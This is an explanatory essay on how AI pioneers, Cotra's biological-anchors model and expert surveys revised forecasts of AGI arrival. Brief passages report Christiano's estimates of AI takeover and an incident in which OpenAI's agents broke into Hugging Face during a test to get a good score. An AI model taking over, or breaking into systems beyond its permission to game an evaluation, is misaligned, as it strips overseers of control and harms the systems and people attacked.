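The new evidence was what the models could do. Hinton has said he had long considered it a milestone for a model to explain why a joke is funny, and that PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, reached it. This was the closest thing he had to a test, though he doesn't seem to have published it as one beforehand.

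The argument does remove one reason for a late date, the belief that engineers must first discover how the brain learns, a breakthrough that could take 50 years. If the existing method already learns as well as the brain or better, they don't need that breakthrough. The argument also makes it less likely that AI would stop at human level, because a company could run thousands of copies with different experiences and merge what they learn.

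Hinton's argument about weights doesn't establish how much more computing or data the method needs, or whether text and video contain what is missing. Copies also help only with experience that can be gathered in parallel. Ten thousand copies can read 10,000 books in the time one takes to read a single book, but they can't find out by next week how patients fare ten years after an operation. A reader could accept Hinton's argument and still have a median AGI forecast of 2060, or reject it and expect AGI in 2030 because of METR's time horizons.

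### Bengio names the missing piece

Bengio, who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, wrote in an August 2023 essay on his website that he had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries". He now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio at first found ChatGPT's mistakes reassuring, but after a couple of months he was more impressed by how well it handled language, which he had expected to take much longer. He thought such models had acquired something like human intuition but still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. He had been working on that gap himself and thought it might take only a few years to close, so he shortened his timeline. Reasoning models arrived at the end of 2024, and developers made fast progress on this kind of reasoning, though it isn't clear that they have closed the gap.

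However, Bengio's estimate moved further than ChatGPT alone could justify. If the 10% outside his new range is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2043. Suppose his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" allowed a 10% chance of it within 20 years. Going from 10% to 95% multiplies the odds by 171, from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1. Even if the old figure was 20%, the odds rose by a factor of 76. It's hard to believe that ChatGPT was 76 times more likely in a world where human-level AI would arrive within 20 years than in one where it wouldn't. Either his new range was too confident or he hadn't thought hard about the old one. Bengio favours the second explanation, and has said that he looked away from the subject for years, partly because nobody likes to think that their life's work might do harm.

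Bengio has since shortened his timeline a little. In 2025 he cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months. That October he told The Wall Street Journal that five to ten years was very plausible for the most serious risks, and that governments should prepare in case it was three. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic because of research at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded, on AI without goals of its own.

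### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on how minds might arise from systems that refer to themselves. In a June 2022 article in The Economist, he published questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. It gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Its answers also included the claim that President Obama doesn't have a prime number of friends because he isn't a prime number. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

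A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, soon weakened the test. When told to answer "yo be real" to any question that made no sense, GPT-3 did so for Hofstadter's questions and still answered sensible ones. It could therefore tell the difference when asked to. By default, it continued the pattern of a quiz, in which every question has an answer. Hofstadter had shown that GPT-3's answers couldn't be trusted, but not that it couldn't recognise nonsense.

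A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that people would soon be "eclipsed". Part of him thought this would take 5 years and part thought 20, the two ends of Hinton's range, while another part had no idea. He had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about.

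Hofstadter's reason was that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network like those in GPT-4 and similar models, where signals pass in one direction only. His books had argued that thought depends on loops. He could have defended that idea by arguing that a language model reads back each token it writes before choosing the next, which makes a long chain of thought a kind of loop. Instead, he accepted the models' performance as evidence against his theory.

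The speed of AI's improvement frightened Hofstadter, even though GPT-4's writing did not impress him. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he complained that a text GPT-4 had written in his voice, explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was generic and unlike anything he would say. These views are compatible, since one can think a model writes badly and still expect its successors to write well. His fear was also older than ChatGPT, and his 2022 column was an exception to it. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, recalls in a 2019 book that he had told a room of Google engineers years before that he was terrified AI would turn out to be easy.

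### Christiano's probabilities and the Hinton Lectures

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. For years his timelines were longer than those of many colleagues in AI safety. Dwarkesh Patel, summarizing their 2023 podcast interview, described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest". Christiano gave numerical forecasts for different events at different times.

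| When | Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% |
| April 2023 | An AI takeover, at any date | 22% |
| October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the Sun) by 2030 | 15% |
| October 2023 | The same by 2040 | 40% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
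| November 2026 | An AI takeover within three years | "High risk", with no number |
| November 2026 | A takeover if developers built AI as fast as they could | About a coin flip |

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) takes the September 2026 figures from Gizmodo. They show a large change in his view. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that the necessary technology would exist by 2030, and in September 2026 he gave the same chance that it would have gone catastrophically wrong by 2029. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable, because a takeover might require less capability than building a Dyson sphere. The September figures also imply that the risk rises, from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two.

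On November 9, 2026, in Toronto, Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures, a series that Hinton hosts with the AI Safety Foundation. He opened by saying that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military. He saw "meaningful risk" even within 6 to 12 months, though much of the risk lay further out. He also said that no existing model could put a number on this risk, and that any figure is somebody's opinion.

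Many people would call a 15% chance of losing control of the world within three years a high risk, so the lectures may not contradict the September figures. He quantified only one change, and it is smaller than the headlines suggested. According to Infobae, he said he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds over two months, based on low-confidence data. If the three-year risk depended entirely on that acceleration, his 15% would rise in proportion, to 20%.

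His reasons were mostly about speed:

- On a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours, AI systems did less than 2% acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%, by his account.
- He thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the previous decade had.
- Machine learning resembles mathematics closely enough that the same could happen there. In the second lecture, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports, he granted that it is "messier" and needs more computing for experiments, but pointed out that companies invest far more in it.
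- He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

The freelance result is the most informative of these, since clients' jobs are less tidy than proofs that a computer can check. It is consistent with Naam's data from Google and OpenAI, in which models managed only minutes of work. Naam required 80% success, and a model that completes 40% of ten-hour jobs may well be that reliable only on very short ones. Christiano also spent much of the first lecture on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The attack is evidence about what agents will do to get a good score, which bears on how dangerous advanced AI would be but is weak evidence about when it will arrive.

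Christiano had reached most of this view before METR published its report on Anthropic on November 5. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quoted him telling reporters there was "a real chance" that within 6 to 18 months AI systems could beat humanity in an open fight if they wanted one.

Hinton responded two days after the first lecture. He said that he was used to scaring other people with his ten years, and that hearing Christiano say it might happen in the next 18 months was "terrifying". He planned to pass this on to the leaders of the 27 EU countries, who met in Dublin that Friday for their first summit on AI. Hinton repeated Christiano's estimate and said it alarmed him, but he gave no new date of his own, so his words don't show that Christiano had convinced him, as a widely quoted post on X announced. His shortened version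 of the claim also sounds like an expected arrival time, whereas Christiano had described a risk that begins within 18 months.

### Evidence or a change of mood

Someone who thinks these revisions follow fashion can point to 2025, when forecasts got shorter and then longer within months, which made Wiblin (2026) wonder whether it was just "vibes and mood". But the pioneers didn't swing. Hinton gave the same range in August 2025 as in 2023, and Bengio's was slightly shorter that autumn. If they had been following the crowd, they would have lengthened their timelines too. (A less kind reading is that Hinton's range is so wide that very little could move it.)

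A bigger problem is that these reversals may not be independent. Hinton and Bengio have been close colleagues for decades, and Hinton introduced Christiano's lectures. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and that the people who warn about AI takeover are still a small, closely connected group. If friends influence each other's views, four reversals may be little more informative than one. Eminence also doesn't make researchers much better at predicting dates. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

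The forecasters at the AI Futures Project documented the reasons for their revision most clearly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They read METR's report on Anthropic as implying a speedup of 1.7 times, and cite this as the cause of their revision. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them think one will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

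Whether they moved too far depends on how strong the report's evidence is. METR thought the total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI's study, published the following week, found only a small increase in the pace of its models on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research. The report does not address the next step, from a machine that can do AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything, which people with long timelines usually doubt because it may require data from outside the field.

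The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a different diagnosis in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He thinks the November revisions went in the right direction, but that many people were updating late, since the companies had been describing their internal progress for months. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Late correction would also explain the timing of Hinton's change, since he had known about weight sharing for a decade before GPT-4 made him take it seriously. When people finally examine a belief they have neglected for years, it can change a lot in a week, and outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from a change of mood.

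A list of pioneers who shortened their timelines leaves out those who didn't, such as LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun regards fluent language as an easier problem than dealing with the physical world, so he had less reason to change his view after ChatGPT. Bengio had thought that mastery of language was itself decades away. Anyone who defers to Hinton and Bengio because of the prize has to count LeCun's view too, which makes the split two to one. People have better reason to revise their own timelines if they shared Bengio's old assumption about language, because ChatGPT refuted that assumption but not LeCun's.

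## Ajeya Cotra's forecast from computing power

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, better known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable model and when somebody could afford it, whereas Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter went by what they saw models do. Her median was about 2050. She has since moved it much earlier, and because she published her inputs, other people could look for the one that was wrong.

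Her milestone was transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI that could do most remote jobs would not qualify if firms adopted it slowly. Her calculation gives only the year when somebody could afford to train such a model, and building it could take longer.

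### The biological comparisons

Cotra measured training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. OpenAI had used about $10^{23}$ of them to train GPT-3. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so she took several estimates from biology:

- **A lifetime.** If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, it does $10^{24}$ in 30 years, which is about $10^9$ seconds.
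- **Evolution.** Count the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, on the theory that evolution had to run them all to find the human brain. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra's total was about $10^{41}$. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives $10^{45}$, apparently by mistake.)
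- **The genome.** Treat human DNA as the model's parameters and evolution as its training. The genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so this estimate is far below the one for evolution.
- **Brain-sized networks.** Imagine an ordinary neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate the cost of training it with the methods of 2020.

The last comparison needs one more quantity, the length of the tasks in training. If a model must work for an hour before anyone can tell whether it did well, each training example costs an hour of computation. Roughly,

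$$\text{training FLOP} \approx \text{FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds per example} \times \text{number of examples}$$

Cotra's median estimate for the number of training examples was 22 trillion. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, training takes about $7\times10^{29}$ FLOP if each example lasts 32 seconds, the middle of her range for short tasks. It takes about $7\times10^{32}$ FLOP if each example lasts nine hours, and about $7\times10^{35}$ if each lasts a year.

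The estimates run from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$. The lowest is too low if taken literally. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, so it passed $10^{24}$ by about 2022, but the resulting models could not do most remote jobs. Cotra turned each comparison into a range and gave each range a weight, with most of the weight on the brain-sized networks.

### From computation to a year

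Let *t* be the number of years after 2020. Somebody can afford the training run when

$$S(t)\times H(t) \;\ge\; C\times 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *S* is how many dollars a developer will spend on one run, *H* is the FLOP a dollar buys, *C* is the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, and *h* is how many years better algorithms take to halve that need.

As an example in round numbers, suppose *C* is $10^{35}$ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and some company is willing to spend $100 billion ($10^{11}$). Cotra estimated that a dollar bought $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020 and expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. In 2020 the company could therefore buy $10^{28}$ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of $10^7$. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, then by 2049 a dollar buys about 3,000 times more FLOP and the computation needed is about 3,000 times smaller,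 which together close the gap.

If better algorithms instead halve the computation needed every year, and nothing else changes, after about 16.6 years hardware is 100 times cheaper and the computation needed is 100,000 times smaller. That is a combined factor of $10^7$, as before, and it moves the date twelve years earlier, to about 2037.

A tenfold error in spending changes the dates much less. If the company spends only $10 billion, the first date is four years later and the second a little over two years later. Replacing nine-hour examples with year-long ones multiplies *C* by 1,000, which delays the date by 12 years in the slow case and 7 in the fast one. The choice of biological comparison therefore mattered a good deal at the growth rate Cotra assumed in 2020, but it matters less the faster algorithms improve.

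The full calculation differs from this example in two ways. Spending grows quickly at first, while training runs are cheap, and slows once they cost tens of billions of dollars. And the answer is a probability for each year, from the weights *w* and the ranges for *C*:

$$P(\text{affordable by } t) = \sum_i w_i\, P\!\left(C_i \le S(t)\,H(t)\,2^{t/h}\right)$$

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explanation of the method on Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median at the time was about 2050.

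### The 2022 update

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040. She now gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in 2020) and 60% by 2050. Her reasons, roughly in her order of importance, were:

1. She had lowered the bar. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it was enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI researchers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year.
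2. Such a model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That had been her main reason for expecting long training tasks.
3. She gave separate weight to simply scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain, with examples of about one second instead of 32.
4. Her forecasts for spending, hardware and algorithms had been plain trend lines. She now thought that profitable AI would attract more research money, and that AI would do some of the research.
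5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, when it could have stopped.
6. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.
7. She had underestimated what a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

The last one is easy to put into the worked example, where it brings the date forward from 2049 to 2045.

She also listed reasons for later dates, which she found weaker. Companies were making less money from language models than she had expected. DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper had also shown that developers should train large models on more text than earlier work implied, so a model the size of a brain would need more data and therefore more computation.

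Readers disagreed about that last point. One replied that a better training recipe can't push the date later, since anyone could still use the old one. The effect depends on what the forecast uses the brain to estimate. If the brain sets the size of the model, needing more data means that training takes more computing power. If it sets only how capable the model must be, a smaller network trained on more data might be enough, which would move the date earlier.

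### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he did not trust the anchors as evidence about AI, and he expected a change in AI methods that could not be expressed as a steady gain in efficiency. He also thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner. His argument therefore pointed to earlier dates, but others who expected a change in methods concluded the opposite and treated Cotra's date as a lower bound.

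The best evidence that the anchors carry some information comes from comparing machines with their natural counterparts. If human engineering lags behind nature by a similar factor in several fields, one can guess the factor for brains. A defender of the method, replying to Yudkowsky in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, admits that the support for this is an eight-page document and a handful of cases. He considers biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that people have tried. That was probably a fair judgment in 2020, when the alternatives were mostly intuition.

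Yudkowsky's objection has a practical side too. One forecaster remembers changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. A critic answered that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing the inputs that suit their intuitions. The forecaster said that working through the inputs had instead changed his intuitions. Even so, readers can't infer much about the date someone got just from knowing that they used biological anchors.

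Other critics questioned particular inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole calculation depended on the assumption that computer chips would keep getting cheaper. He also briefly criticised the forecast for algorithms as weak. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and for hardware prices.

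Cotra left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which made her dates too late. When Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, added it in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. She also left out events that could halt progress, which made her dates too early. A reader of the 2022 update pointed out that regulation could delay AI by decades.

### Which input was wrong

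In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander argues that Cotra got most of the calculation right but one input badly wrong. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the assumptions behind Davidson's model, most of which Cotra's model shares. Spending and hardware prices had changed about as expected, but algorithms had improved much faster. Cotra assumed they would improve by 30% a year, equivalent to a halving time of 2.5 years, while Epoch found 200%, or a threefold gain every year.

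Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. The computation this took fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like this one but not yet on a model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other input, and that some readers would want to adjust the figure toward faster progress instead.

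They would have been right, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress on hard tasks can be about ten times as fast as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

In the worked example, using the study's 16-month halving time without Cotra's adjustment moves the date from 2049 to 2040. Using Epoch's threefold yearly gain, which means halving about every seven and a half months, moves it to 2032. Cotra's caution therefore accounts for about nine years of the error, and the study's slow rate for about eight.

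Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. By these figures, algorithms explain about three quarters of the difference (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest is probably due to companies lengthening their training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had treated as fixed in length.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what people in the field now expect, but their forecasts often rest on similar reasoning. Epoch's data show that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but they can't show that her estimate of how much growth AGI requires was right. At 10.7-fold a year, effective computing power will have grown by about six orders of magnitude between 2020 and the end of 2026, half of the twelve in the example. We still don't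 know whether the other six are enough or far too many, which is the question the anchors were supposed to answer.

Some of the progress also came from computation left out of Cotra's forecast, which counted only the computation used in training. The length of tasks that AI models can do, measured by how long they take people, began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models started to use more computation while answering. Alexander thinks the omission is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and a contributor to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* agrees that her mistake leaves the method intact.

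### Whether events or opinion moved her

A commenter on the retrospective suggested, as another explanation for the late date, that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, he speculated, she would have adjusted something else to get back to a respectable year. He pointed out that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because only one suitable study of algorithms existed. The commenter answered that the 2022 update had shortened her timeline in about five other ways without changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

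Cotra attributed her 2022 update mostly to thinking more and talking with people, rather than to new events. Of her seven reasons, only the continued success of scaling and the benchmark scores were new developments. She thanked particular colleagues for several of the others. She also worried about bias towards earlier dates, because most of her friends expected AI soon and rarely criticised her for dates that were too early, and about bias against a big change, because it would make her earlier work look unreasonable.

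Cotra gave reasons for her update that others could check. She had made a tenfold error about hardware prices, and anyone can assess her argument that automating AI research is enough for AI to count as transformative. Readers should have revised their own forecasts because of those arguments, without counting her new median as further evidence. Nobody's opinion led her to the input that mattered most, the rate of algorithmic progress. The issue was public by August 2022, when a reader commenting on the update cited a researcher at Epoch and asked whether better algorithms were now halving the required computing power every year instead of every 2.5 years.

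Events played a much larger part in her next revision. In late 2023 and early 2024 Open Philanthropy funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. Cotra expected models to master them in two to three years. About a year later they were on course to do it in 1 to 1.5 years, and she wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter. But she also reported that she had again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who don't program. For example, no agent could yet book her flights well enough for her to use it.

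| When | Milestone | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI becomes affordable | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (the model's output) |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
| About 2025 | A weaker milestone in AI research | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |

A reader inferred the 2025 dates, because Cotra said only that hers were one or two years later than a colleague's. Her forecast moved from 2040 partly because the milestone was lower.

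The last forecast, from her blog Planned Obsolescence, uses an unusually concrete definition, under which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat the world's best expert in every field by the same date. In the same post she scored the predictions she had registered in December 2024. She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but had underestimated leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025, predicting about $17 billion when it was about $30.5 billion. She suspected that part of this error came from too low a starting figure. Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure that accurately.

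## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and tournaments are harder to check than Cotra's forecast, because they combine the guesses of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom never explain theirs. An outsider can check only how the organisers worded the question, who answered, and whether the group's earlier answers came true. Most groups underestimated AI progress over the next few years. Their dates for human-level AI have moved earlier since 2022, but some are still decades away.

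### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks them when machines will be able to do every task, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have barely changed since 2016. Respondents assume science continues without major disruption, and they estimate when machines could do the work, not when firms would use them.

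Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI milestone being reached. Others get a list of dates and give a probability for each. An analyst then has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts averages them, and its headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

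| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from the page for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the September 2026 report on the latest survey. The dates for every task come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about that report. The 2023 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives the 2022 date as 2060, a year later than the Portfolio article does.

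The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Most of the fall came in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change could come from asking different people.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at those six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The direction of any bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. But Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less and whose staff tend to give earlier dates.

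The 2042 date also differs less from earlier estimates than it appears to in the table. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a lower bar than the one AI Impacts set in 2016, which probably explains why their date was earlier.

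Scott Alexander graded the researchers' shorter-term forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk. He concluded that the experts in the 2016 survey, which covered 32 milestones, had overall got the pace "just right". The 2022 group did worse. It expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months of the survey.

### Every task or every occupation

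Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job. It is therefore inconsistent to expect the full automation of occupations later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put full automation 104 years later in the 2022 survey, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. AI Impacts randomly gave each person only one of the two questions, so individual respondents didn't contradict themselves, but two random halves of the same group should give compatible answers.

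Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large, but think that the different definitions and wording explain part of it. One likely cause is that respondents have hard-to-automate jobs in mind when they answer the question about all occupations. Just before it, they estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one they think would be among the last to be automated. Someone who reads "every task" may instead picture a very capable general machine without thinking of a task it would struggle with.

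The two groups disagree much less about the near future. In 2023, the group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027, and the group asked about occupations gave a 10% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2037. The wording therefore mostly affects how long people expect the hardest jobs to take to automate.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and got 2047 from the tasks question alone, 2110 from the occupations question alone and 2073 from both combined. The choice of question thus changes the date by 63 years, while eight years of AI progress changed the answer to the tasks question by 19. Quoting "2047" or "2042" as what AI researchers expect is misleading without the question's wording. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. Since 2022, the answers to both questions have moved a long way in the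 same direction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who included superforecasters and experts on particular risks, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and could change their answers.

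By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had placed on what AI then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
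| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8%, and both were about half of Yudkowsky's 16%. The four results weren't independent, since better training of language models contributed to all of them. If they had been, they would have favoured the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. If the four count as one result of average strength, the factor is about 2.8, which would move someone who had trusted both groups equally to 74% confidence in the experts' view of AI.

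The experts may have done better on AI because they expected more progress in every field, which made them less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

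Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one group did better. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on most other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so they knew how fast scores could move.

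### The 2026 panel and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert forecast AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

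Those years depend on a demanding definition. AGI here is a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

A system that beat 90% of lawyers, accountants and programmers, but not 90% of novelists, would not qualify. But the definition excludes physical work, so difficulty automating jobs like plumbing can't delay this milestone as it can delay high-level machine intelligence.

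The years are also conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore somewhere around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of separate questions don't have to fit together.)

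Asking what panelists will agree on adds a further complication, because a member who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. A critic who writes as titotal raised this problem with an earlier question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The report had presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario as the closest match.

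A poll that used an easier definition of AGI produced much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two thirds therefore expected it by 2031 or thought it had arrived. The sample is small and came from a different pool, so the wording can't explain the whole difference from 2050, and the two results aren't directly comparable.

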